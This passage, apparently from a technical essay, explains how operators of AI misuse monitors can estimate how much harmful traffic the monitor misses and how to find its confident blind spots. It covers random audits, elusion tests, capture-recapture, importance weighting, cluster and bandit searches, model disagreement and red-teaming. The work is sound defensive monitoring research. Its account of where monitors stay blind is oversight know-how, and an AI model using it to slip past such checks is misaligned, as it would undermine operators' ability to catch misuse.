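Researchers could test this directly with public data. They could remove one kind of misuse from a monitor's first training set and make several copies of the monitor. Each copy would get the same stream of cases and the same label budget, but a different rule for selecting which cases to label. After several rounds of retraining, the researchers would count how many cases of the missing kind each copy still missed, using a random sample that people had labelled regardless of the monitor's scores. One copy would need to be retrained on randomly chosen cases. Without that comparison,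 which the driving experiment lacked, researchers couldn't tell whether a copy missed cases because of a gap in the labels or a limit of the model.

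## Estimating how much a monitor misses

An operator who calculates recall from reviewed cases alone tends to overestimate it. Suppose that one day the reviewers in the running example read all 400 flagged cases and the other 300 in the uncertain band. They find 400 cases of misuse, of which the monitor flagged 300, so its recall appears to be 75%. But another 200 cases of misuse score 0.002 and nobody reads them, so the true recall is 300 of 600, or 50%. If reviewers read only the flagged cases, measured recall is always 100%.

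### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but doctors seldom recommend one after a normal screening result, so the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) looks too high. Researchers call this verification bias, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

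Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. For a monitor, it is

recall = F·h₁ / (F·h₁ + P·h₀),

where F is the number of flagged cases and P the number of passed cases. Reviewers check some cases in each group, and h₁ and h₀ are the shares of the checked cases that turn out to be harmful. The formula extends each share to the whole group.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy gives an estimated 67 cancers among all those with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans, which lowers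 sensitivity to 57%. The change can be smaller in real data. In a breast cancer study, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the chance of a biopsy doesn't depend on whether they have the disease. The monitor's reviewers violate the equivalent assumption when they read only the passed cases in the uncertain band. A third of those 300 cases are misuse, and the formula applies that rate to all 99,600 passed cases, which gives a recall of 0.9%. Treating the uncertain band as a separate group removes that error, but then the group that scores 0.002 contains no checked cases, so its h₀ is 0/0 and recall can't be calculated.

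A prostate cancer trial came close to this situation. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, which he was given because software had spotted a suspicious area. The correction applies his result to the other 220, so if his biopsy had found significant cancer, the correction would have counted 220 more cancers. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of the people who test negative.

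A few random checks may still give an unreliable estimate. If Cronin and Vickers' 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, corrected sensitivity would have been 77%; with one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to about 70%.

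### How many cases a random audit needs

Suppose reviewers read 50 cases a day, drawn at random from all the monitor's traffic, for a total of 1,500 in 30 days. The unfamiliar misuse makes up 0.2% of traffic, so they should find about three cases of it, but there is a 5% chance (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰) that they find none.

Three finds give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 580 such cases a day. Even if the operator knew about the other 400 cases of daily misuse, recall could be anywhere from 31% to 68%.

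For rare misuse, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many cases reviewers find. The relative error shrinks with the square root of that number, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 100 cases. If 0.2% of reviews turn up misuse, finding 100 cases takes 50,000 reviews, or nearly three years at 50 a day.

If the audit finds no harmful cases, the operator can still use the "rule of three" to calculate an upper bound on their rate. When a fraction p of cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If an audit of 1,500 cases finds none, the bound is 0.2%, or 200 cases a day, which is as much unfamiliar misuse as the monitor actually receives.

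An operator can use the same rule to work out how much auditing a claim of high recall requires. The monitor catches 300 cases of misuse a day, so for a recall of at least 90% it can miss no more than 33 a day, or 0.033% of the cases it passes. To support that claim, the operator would need to audit about 9,000 randomly chosen passed cases and find no misuse. At 50 cases a day, the audit would take six months.

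These calculations treat the rate as constant. If the unfamiliar misuse began only in the last five days of the month, the audit would find half a case on average and would have a 61% chance of finding none. A longer audit gives a better estimate of the average rate but is slow to show a change.

### Sampling some scores more heavily

An audit can sample cases from different score ranges at different rates, as long as the operator knows the rates and none of them is zero. The operator then weights each harmful case that reviewers find by one divided by its chance of selection, as with Stripe's released payments.

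Suppose the operator splits the 500 daily reviews into 400 for flagged cases, 50 for cases just below the threshold, and 50 for cases that score 0.002. The table shows what reviewers would find on average in 30 days.

| Score range | Cases | Reviewed | Misuse found | Weight | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Uncertain band, below 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
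| About 0.002 | 2,979,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 1,986 | 5,958 |

Estimated recall is 9,000/17,958, or 50%, which is correct. But each find in the last row represents almost 2,000 cases, so two finds instead of three would raise the estimate to 56%, and four would lower it to 45%. In about one month in twenty there are no finds, and the estimate is 75%, the same as if nobody had read the low-scoring cases.

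The operator could improve the estimate by moving 40 of the 50 daily borderline reviews to low-scoring cases. Ten borderline reviews a day would still give a good estimate for that range, because a third of borderline cases are misuse. The extra low-scoring reviews would raise the expected number of misuse cases found there from three to about five, and reduce the typical error in the last row from about 3,400 cases to 2,600. But reviewers would find fewer borderline misses to use in training.

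### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers often have to search huge collections of documents and give the other side everything relevant. In technology-assisted review, a model ranks the documents and lawyers read those most likely to be relevant, so relevant documents that the model ranks low go unread. People are poor judges of how many remain. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%.

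In the elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the search discarded. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed.

A low elusion rate does not imply high recall. The monitor misses half of all misuse, yet its elusion rate is only 0.3% (300 misses in 99,600 passed cases). In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark that parties might agree on, but warns that a low rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare.

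In that case, Deal Genius had discarded 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them, and found two relevant ones. Favro, the court-appointed special master, calculated an elusion rate of 0.08%. The discarded set had since grown to 662,502 documents, so he estimated that it held about 530 relevant ones, ten times the 54 that Deal Genius had just produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

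A further keyword search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which were in the sample. Favro therefore questioned the test's reliability, although a sample of that size had only an 11% chance of including any of the 28, and the test had already implied that hundreds of relevant documents remained.

The usual sample size is also a poor fit for rare targets. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that quoting this margin only amounts to describing a random sample of about 2,400. The margin is in percentage points of the whole collection, so for the monitor it would be about 2,000 cases a day, nearly seven times as many as it catches. The actual uncertainty is smaller when harm is rare, but it can still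 be large compared with the number of cases caught.

*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example where a small sample is enough. Reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discards, so the elusion rate is between 0.06% and 0.81%. The search has already found about 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is between 83% and 99%. If reviewers found three missed cases in a sample of 1,078 that the monitor had passed, its recall would be between 27% and 83%, because it catches only 300 cases a day.

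### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. An operator can apply the same reasoning to two detectors. If the first detects *a* harmful cases, the second detects *b*, and *m* of those cases are detected by both, the estimated total number of harmful cases is *ab*/*m*.

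Suppose the operator adds a second monitor that also catches 300 of the 600 cases of misuse. If the two monitors' misses are independent, both monitors catch 150 of the same cases, and the estimate is 300 × 300/150 = 600, which is correct.

Now suppose both monitors miss all 200 cases of the unfamiliar kind, and each independently catches 300 of the other 400. They then catch 225 of the same cases. The estimated total falls to 400, which omits the 200 unfamiliar cases, and the first monitor's recall appears to be 75%. The overlap between Jev's misses and those of other judges suggests that monitors may well share errors in this way.

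Other versions use more than two searches. Chao's estimator uses the number of cases found exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂, to estimate that f₁²/(2f₂) cases remain unfound. If 60 cases were found once and 30 were found twice, the estimate is another 60. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when lawyers can stop reading. It describes an optimistic rule based on the best estimate of the total and a conservative rule based on the estimate's 95% confidence interval. Both worked well in simulations, but only with a new way of sampling documents, because ordinary active learning doesn't produce the data the estimator needs. Like the two-monitor formula, Chao's estimator can't count a kind of case that every search is certain to miss.

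A random audit can act as the second detector. Because it selects cases at random, its chance of including a case of misuse doesn't depend on whether the monitor missed that case. If reviewers checked 1,500 random cases, they would find about nine cases of misuse. The monitor would have flagged four or five of them, which again puts its recall at about 50%.

### Estimates from selectively chosen labels

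Labels collected for training can distort a performance estimate in either direction. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested software that shows users an estimate of their classifier's F1 while they label examples. A simulated user labelled 200 product reviews, ten at a time. The software estimated F1 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the labels and testing on the rest. The researchers compared this estimate with the F1 on 10,000 separate reviews.

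With uncertainty sampling, the estimate was more than 0.1 too low on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, recognising reviews of films and television, it was too high throughout. That category was the rarest of the four, with 6.45% of reviews. Uncertainty sampling still usually produced better classifiers than random sampling did. On the film task, true F1 was 0.67 with uncertainty sampling and 0.26 with random sampling.

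In the running example, the error can go either way. The monitor's precision and recall are both two thirds in the uncertain band, so labels from the band alone give an F1 of 0.67. The true F1 is 0.60, so this estimate is too high. Without the 200 cases of unfamiliar misuse, the true F1 would be 0.75, and the same estimate would be too low. An operator who sees only those labels cannot tell the two situations apart.

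Levonian and colleagues also tried choosing two of every ten reviews at random and estimating F1 from those alone. This reduced the bias, but the estimates varied more because they used only 40 of the 200 labels. On the film task, 40 random reviews would include two or three positive ones on average. Another active learning method, designed to allow unbiased estimates, trained classifiers no better than random sampling and gave worse estimates of their performance.

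OpenAI's 2022 check used selectively chosen texts to estimate its annotators' recall rather than a model's. For each category of harm, auditors relabelled ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The marked texts could include harmless ones that annotators had wrongly marked. The high-scoring texts could include harmful ones that annotators had overlooked, so they were used to estimate recall.

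Markov and colleagues had a good reason not to choose the texts at random. Harmful texts are so rare that in a random sample, annotators could agree with auditors almost all the time without recognising a single harmful text. At the rate OpenAI found for hateful threats, auditors would have to read about 5,900 random prompts, on average, to find one.

However, the check can't reveal harmful texts that annotators overlook and the model scores below 50%. Suppose annotators recognise 95% of the harmful texts that the model scores highly, but only 40% of an unfamiliar kind that it scores near zero. The check would put their recall at about 95%. If the model learned to pass that kind from the annotators' mistakes, the check would be least likely to sample the texts they get wrong. Adding some low-scoring texts would help, but auditors would need many to find even a few harmful ones.

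### Reviewer error

An elusion test assumes that reviewers correctly judged every document they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Second reviewers then check samples of the documents already read, and find that 10% of those marked relevant are irrelevant and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. Recall is therefore 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

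An error rate of 40% is extreme, and the article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But when O'Halloran and colleagues had ten barristers review documents from a real Irish lawsuit, elusion tests gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall. In the five comparisons that ACEDS quotes from that study, the elusion test's estimate of recall was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the estimate from a sample that included reviewed documents.

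The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in June 2026. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes how a 24-person team and an AI tool each reviewed the same 45,004 documents. According to ACEDS, an elusion test put the team's recall at 100%, but an expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions put it at 64%. Apparently the team had read most of the relevant documents it missed and marked them irrelevant. In April 2025, a US magistrate judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a plan to rely on an elusion test alone and ordered sampling from all the documents.

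An audit of a monitor should therefore include some cases that reviewers have already judged. Errors in the audit itself matter even more, because each low-scoring find has such a large weight. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless conversations as misuse. Among the 1,500 low-scoring conversations in the table, they would report seven or eight false finds along with the three real ones, and estimated recall would drop from 50% to about 27%. If they recognised only half of the unfamiliar misuse and made no other errors, estimated recall would rise to about 60%.

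The operator can correct most false finds with little effort by having other reviewers reread the ten or so reported cases. Finding the misuse that the first reviewers overlooked would mean rereading all 1,500. Even then, the result may depend on who reads them, as it did with the two annotators in Lee and colleagues' audit. A clearer written policy might help with borderline replies, but if reasonable people disagree about what counts as misuse, recall has no single true value.

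### Privacy

Almost all the messages read in a random audit of low-scoring conversations come from people who have done nothing wrong. About 1,497 of the 1,500 conversations in the table are harmless, and some may contain medical, legal or family matters. Masking personal information, as OpenAI's 2022 pipeline did, protects users, but it can also hide misuse. A request to work out a stranger's daily movements may look like ordinary travel planning once the name and addresses are removed.

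Access rules can depend on the monitor's verdict, as Anthropic's terms for training on opted-out users' conversations do. If staff could read opted-out conversations only when the monitor had flagged them, confident misses in those conversations could never be sampled, and weighting the sample could not correct for their absence.

Using the conversations reviewers can read to estimate misuse in those they can't works only if misuse is equally common in both. People planning misuse may well prefer settings that keep reviewers from reading their conversations. Suppose reviewers can't read a fifth of the low-scoring traffic, and that fifth contains half of the unfamiliar misuse. The operator would estimate 125 such cases a day instead of the actual 200, and a recall of 57% instead of 50%.

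Having another model read the sample would protect privacy, but that model would miss any errors it shares with the monitor. The operator could also audit fewer conversations. If reviewers read 25 low-scoring conversations a day instead of 50, they would expect to find one or two cases of the unfamiliar misuse in a month, and the chance of finding none would rise from 5% to 22%.

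## Selection rules that can find confident errors

The simplest way to deal with a blind spot is to give reviewers some randomly drawn cases in every round and add any unfamiliar misuse they find to the training set.

### A fixed random share

Suppose the operator in the running example gives 50 of the 500 daily reviews to random cases and the other 450 to the uncertain band. Reviewers then label about 225 cases of misuse a day from the band instead of 250, but they also find a case of the unfamiliar kind every ten days on average. By then, the monitor has passed about 2,000 such cases. If that kind were a tenth as common, reviewers would find one every 100 days on average.

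Three such labels a month may not change the monitor's scores much, but reviewers can use them to search the passed messages for similar wording. If this search achieved the 15-fold gain that Velipasaoglu and colleagues got on news stories, 3% of the retrieved messages would be misuse, and 100 reviews would find three more cases, as many as a month of random checks.

Selecting some cases for review at random doesn't depend on the monitor's scores or on guesses about future misuse. It fails when the misuse is too rare to turn up within the review budget, or when reviewers don't recognise a harmful case. The drawback also appears sooner than the benefit, as in the card fraud experiment, where 300 random checks would have found less than one fraud on average.

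### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

An operator can favour uncertain cases and still keep every case in play. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, describe a procedure that handles cases one at a time:

1. A case arrives, and the rule calculates a probability p from the case and the labels so far. The more useful the label is likely to be, the higher p is.
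2. The rule sends the case to a reviewer with probability p.
3. If the reviewer labels it, the label enters the training set with a weight of 1/p.
4. Training minimises the weighted loss.

The weighted loss of a model h after T cases is

L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Q/p) × loss(h(x), y),

where Q is 1 if a reviewer labelled the case and 0 if not. Q equals 1 with probability p, so Q/p averages 1, and L(h) is correct on average for all the traffic, including the cases nobody read.

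The weights can solve the problem in Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example, where about 500 labels from the left half of group 3 outnumbered a single late label from group 2. Suppose the rule labels every case in group 3 and 1% of everything else. Out of 20,000 cases, reviewers label 500 from the left half of group 3, each with a weight of 1, and about ten from group 2, each with a weight of 100. The group 2 labels then have a total weight of about 1,000, against 500 for those from the left half of group 3, and training moves the cut-off to the right place. If the rule labels only 0.1% of the other cases, it gets one label from group 2 on average, with a weight of 1,000, but there is a 37% chance that it gets none and the cut-off stays where it was.

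Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below some fixed p_min, the learner converges on the best model of its type, whatever the data. It needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many for a p_min of 0.1 and two million times as many for 0.001. These are worst-case bounds, but small probabilities also cause problems in ordinary use. The table covers 30 days of the running example, in which 6,000 cases of unfamiliar misuse arrive, and compares different probabilities of selecting cases scored 0.002. The last column gives the standard deviation of the misuse cases' total weight in training, as a share of the correct total of 6,000.

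| Chance of selection | Reviews a day | Weight of each label | Unfamiliar misuse found | Typical error in its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,930 | 10 | 600 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 993 | 100 | 60 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 99 | 1,000 | 6 | 41% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 129% |

At the lowest review probability, there is a 55% chance that reviewers find none of this misuse in the month, leaving no sign of it in the training data. If they find one case, it counts as 10,000, well above the true 6,000. A harmless message that a reviewer mistakenly marks as misuse would also count as 10,000. The budget of 500 reviews a day rules out the probabilities in the first two rows, so the operator has to accept a lot of noise. Engineers often limit very large weights to reduce this noise, but that brings back some of the bias.

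How p is chosen matters as much as the weights. In one version, Beygelzimer and colleagues keep a set of models that still fit the labels reasonably well, and make p the largest difference in loss on the new case between any two of them. If all the remaining models agree, p is zero. This is safe while the traffic stays the same, because the best model very probably remains in the set and a case on which all the models agree can't help choose between them. The reasoning fails when the traffic drifts. If old traffic has narrowed the set to models that all pass a new kind of misuse, p is zero for that kind, so those cases will never be labelled and the models won't be corrected.

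*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) therefore recommends keeping the probability above zero, so that no region goes permanently unsampled. That alone is a weak guarantee, because the probability can still be tiny. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) proves a floor of only 1/kᵏ for the kth case in its algorithm, which is one in ten billion for the tenth case. The paper calls this bound "very crude", and the actual probabilities may be far higher, but an operator would do better to set the floor directly.

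Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a simpler version of this, with a floor of 0.1 and ten decision trees in place of the full set of models. On five standard datasets, the method's error rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than that of training on every label, and on one it was 3.1 points lower. It used between 40% and 82% of the labels. The monitor's reviewers can label only 0.5% of the traffic, a far smaller share than in any of the paper's experiments.

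### Choosing cases from different clusters

Cluster sampling spreads reviews across different kinds of cases. It needs a representation of each case, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar cases get similar lists. A clustering method uses these lists to group the cases, and reviewers read a few from each group, whatever their scores.

Suppose the operator divides each day's 100,000 cases into 250 clusters and reviewers read two random cases from each. If the 200 cases of unfamiliar misuse form their own cluster, reviewers find two of them on the first day. If they share a cluster with 200 harmless cases, reviewers have a 75% chance of finding at least one that day. But if they are in a cluster of 20,000 everyday requests, reviewers will find one about every 50 days, whereas they would find about one a day by reading 500 cases chosen at random from all 100,000. In this example,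 cluster sampling can find twice as many cases as random sampling or only a fiftieth as many, and the operator has no obvious way to know in advance which.

Whether clustering can find confident errors depends mostly on the features it uses. A monitor learns features that separate the harmful cases in its training data from the harmless ones, and it may discard whatever distinguishes a new kind of misuse from ordinary messages. Clustering on the monitor's own features could then group that misuse with ordinary messages. A general language model's features may work better, since the model didn't learn them from the monitor's labels, though they may group messages by topic or language rather than by intent.

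Another diversity rule, the core-set method, picks cases so that no unlabelled case is far from a labelled one. Aljundi, Chumerin and Olmeda Reino, in *Identifying Wrongly Predicted Samples*, tested it on image collections in which half of the classes had a tenth as many examples as the rest. It consistently did worse than the other methods. They suspect it suits much larger batches of labels. The images were mostly digits, written characters and small photographs, so the result is weak evidence about modern text monitors, but it does show that a varied selection doesn't necessarily cover rare classes well.

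Cluster sampling can still give an unbiased estimate of recall. If reviewers draw two cases at random from a cluster of 400, each stands for 200 cases. In the cluster of 20,000, each stands for 10,000, which makes the estimate as noisy as the one in the last row of the table above. The core-set method can't give such an estimate because it doesn't pick cases at random.

### Beat the Machine

People can also look for the errors themselves. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. They went through several designs:

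- At first a worker earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Other people had to check the pages, which took from minutes to hours, so workers couldn't tell how well they were doing.
- Next, workers saw the classifier's verdict immediately. Many then submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were the easiest errors to find, and some cheated by submitting random pages.
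- Attenberg and colleagues then split the task in two, one for each direction of error, so that they could reject submissions of the wrong sort.
- Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A page that it got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and a near miss earned much less.

They compared the results with a standard check, in which student interns read equal numbers of pages from each range of scores. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were over 25% for the workers and 16% for the check. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the standard check were close to the classifier's decision boundary.

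The percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. Workers saw the verdict before submitting a page, so the pages they tried and gave up on aren't counted. Even so, the payments come to roughly 50 cents per error, excluding the cost of human checking, while a random search would need about 20,000 pages to find one missed page of hate speech.

The errors the workers found were also related, since a model trained on some of them could sort the others into misses and false alarms fairly well. That model did poorly on errors from the standard check, and a model trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers found, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors. But Attenberg and colleagues did not show that retraining on the errors the workers found repaired the original classifier, and they warn that too many extreme errors in a training set can do serious damage.

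*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. It approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules, shows a worker one of them, and has the worker look for an exception. For a misuse monitor, the rule might be that messages about homework are harmless, and the worker would try to write a harmful one about homework. This may lead workers to try kinds of input they wouldn't otherwise have tried, but only kinds that the rules describe.

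### Searches that learn from what they find

An algorithm can direct the search instead. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the cases that a model has confidently put in one class, which for a monitor would be "harmless". They group cases with similar features and confidence, and give each group a short description. They then treat the choice of which group to check next as a multi-armed bandit problem, balancing trying new groups against returning to those where they have already found errors.

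The search begins by labelling one random case from each group. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest score, which is the average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups it has rarely tried. An error earns a reward of one, minus the cost of the label. Older results count for less, because each error found leaves fewer in the group.

Suppose the 99,300 cases that score 0.002 are divided into 100 equal groups, and all the unfamiliar misuse is in one group, where it makes up a fifth of the cases. While the search tries every group equally often, it needs about 500 reviews to find its first case of misuse, the same as random choice. After that it does better, because about one review in five in that group finds another case. If the misuse is spread evenly over all the groups, the search never does better than random choice. Lakkaraju and colleagues likewise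 say that no algorithm can beat blind search when the available features don't distinguish the errors.

Maurer and Bennette borrowed their method from the problem of deciding where to build warehouses. Their value for a set S of errors found is

W = Σ log[1/(1 − c)] − average distance from each case to the nearest error in S,

where the sum runs over the errors in S and c is the model's confidence in each. An error made with 99.8% confidence adds 6.2, and one made with 65% confidence adds 1.05. The distance term rewards errors that are spread out, so the search doesn't keep collecting near-copies of one mistake. At each step, the method picks the case with the highest expected gain. It uses 1 − c as the probability of an error until it has seen both a right and a wrong prediction, and from then on it estimates the probability from the labels it has.

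They tested it on 1,000 random samples from each of four datasets, with 100 labels for every 1,000 cases. The score was the number of errors found divided by the number that the model's confidence implied. On two of the datasets, the models were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, and labelling the least confident cases did about as well as any search. The method was typically the best on the other two, where the models were most overconfident at higher confidence levels. On photographs of cats and dogs, classified by a model trained without any black cats, its median score was 1.2 times that of an earlier search designed to cover more of the data, and 1.6 times that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, which did no better there than labelling the least confident cases.

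Those results come from older models, namely word-count classifiers and a small image network. No published work seems to test these searches on a current misuse monitor. A budget of one label for every ten cases is also 20 times the monitor's. If the initial error probability is 1 − c, cases that all score 0.002 start out tied, so this search too may need luck to find its first error.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

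Some newer methods try to find wrong predictions without asking a person to check them. *REAL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) clusters unlabelled texts by a language model's representation of them. It assumes that the most common prediction in each cluster is right, which held for over 80% of texts in early tests, and treats any prediction that differs as a likely error. Clusters with more likely errors get more of the labelling budget.

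On five text datasets, REAL's average accuracy was 0.43 to 0.70 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, but uncertainty sampling found more errors per label on all five. On film reviews, 50% of the examples selected by uncertainty sampling were wrong predictions, compared with 47% for REAL. On the other four datasets, part of the gap arose because REAL's models had fewer errors left to find. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that most errors lay near the decision boundary, and they designed REAL to find errors there.

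REAL could help with a kind of misuse that the monitor sometimes catches. If the monitor flags 400 of 1,000 similar messages, REAL treats the 400 as likely errors and sends some of them to reviewers, who mark them as harmful. Retraining on those labels could then raise the monitor's scores for the other 600. But if the monitor passes all 1,000, its predictions within the cluster all agree, so REAL finds no likely errors there.

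Aljundi and colleagues test each prediction by training the model for a few steps with that prediction as the label, then checking whether its loss on a small labelled holdout set goes up. If it does, the prediction was probably wrong. On handwritten digits, 90% of the first cases they picked were errors, as were 70% of those in the tenth round. For a rule based on disagreement among randomised versions of the network, the figures were 72% and 57%.

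The holdout set needs at least a few examples of every class. This requirement is nearly circular for a blind spot, because someone must already have found the unfamiliar misuse to include it in the holdout set. Confident cases also produce a weak signal. In the fast version of the method with two classes, a case's effect is proportional to the gap between its score and the verdict, which is 0 for a miss. A miss that scores 0.002 therefore has 1/225 of the effect of one that scores 0.45.

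### Disagreement between models

A second model may not be confident about the same things as the first, so comparing their predictions can reveal confident errors. Dong, Zhang and Demartini test this on a cat-and-dog classifier in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*. They first sort the pictures into two clusters, using features from a network trained on other images, and send reviewers the pictures where the cluster and the classifier disagree. Then they train a second network on the reviewers' answers, compare its predictions with the classifier's, and repeat.

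The reported results on the missing black cats are better than those of several simpler methods. Cats and dogs are a favourable case because a good image network separates them without labels. Two clusters of chatbot messages would more likely differ by topic or language than by misuse, so an operator would want a second model that has already learned something about misuse.

Such a model helps only if it flags the unfamiliar misuse at a higher rate than harmless messages. Suppose it flags 1% of the harmless messages that score 0.002, or about 990 a day, and half of the unfamiliar misuse, or 100 cases. If reviewers read 500 of these disagreements, they find about 46 cases of misuse. If the second model instead flags unfamiliar misuse at the same 1% rate as harmless messages, reviewers who read 500 disagreements find about one case, the same number they would find by choosing messages at random.

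The 2026 tests on safety classifiers suggest that comparing a monitor with a second model could expose many of its confident errors or almost none. Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard each shared only about half of Jev's confident misses, so having people review the replies where the two judges disagreed, or where the second judge was unsure, might have caught the other half. But the stronger models in the later audit flagged almost none of the harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, although the labels there were doubtful. A stronger model isn't necessarily a more independent one, so people should also check some cases on which both models agree, as they do at Uber.

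### Red-teaming and synthetic data

Because red-teamers and writers of synthetic examples work outside the retraining loop, they can produce labeled examples of a kind of misuse however low the monitor scores it, and before anyone has tried it in real traffic. They can also do this without reading private conversations. When a kind of misuse is too rare for random checks to find, they may be the only practical source of labels.

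Tests written for particular kinds of harm can only find errors on the kinds someone thought to include. The 2025 BELLS benchmark exposed a weakness on harmful requests for expert advice that might have taken months to show up in random traffic, but it couldn't have exposed a weakness outside its 11 kinds of harm. Asking a language model to write the examples widens the range, but the model may leave out the same things that a monitor built on a similar model fails to recognise.

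A bonus for high-confidence errors, as in Beat the Machine, would discourage red-teamers from submitting many versions of a known attack that only just gets through. But the red-teamers still wouldn't be a random sample of attackers. If they succeed in 27% of their attempts, the operator can't estimate recall from that rate, because real users make different attempts.

Written examples may also differ in style from real misuse, and in OpenAI's 2022 experiment they improved the detection of self-harm much less than labelled traffic did. An operator can reduce the problem by searching stored traffic for messages that resemble a successful attack and having reviewers label them. Any matches give engineers real examples to train on. Finding none is only weak evidence that users aren't making the same request, because they may word it quite differently.

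### The rules compared

Except where noted, the table gives the approximate number of reviews per case of unfamiliar misuse in the running example. The figures depend on the assumptions above, so they are useful mainly for comparing the rules.

| Rule | Confident misses it can reveal | Label cost | Unbiased estimate of recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random share | Any kind, if common enough | 500 | Yes |
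| Importance weighting with a floor | Any kind, if common enough | About 500 among cases scored 0.002 | Yes, but noisy when the floor is low |
| Cluster sampling | Kinds that stand apart in the representation | From 250 to 25,000 | Yes, if reviewers draw at random within every cluster |
| Searches that learn from their finds | Kinds that cluster together | About 500 for the first, then about 5 | No |
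| REAL | Kinds that the monitor sometimes flags | No useful figure for a kind it always passes | No |
| Holdout test | Kinds with examples in the holdout set | Unknown for confident misses | No |
| Disagreement between models | Kinds that the second model flags | 11 if it flags half, 500 if it flags 1% | No, unless reviewers also sample the agreements at random |
| Beat the Machine and red-teaming | Kinds that somebody tries | About 4 submissions per error of any sort in the hate speech test | No |
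| Synthetic examples | Kinds that somebody describes | Writing and checking the examples | No |

An operator can divide the daily budget of 500 reviews among several rules, such as 350 for the uncertain band, 100 for disagreements and 50 for random cases. Reviewers would then label about 175 cases of misuse a day from the band. If the second model flags half of the unfamiliar kind, they would also find about nine cases of it a day among the disagreements. The random reviews would add one every ten days, but they are the only reviews that can find the unfamiliar kind if the second model misses it entirely.
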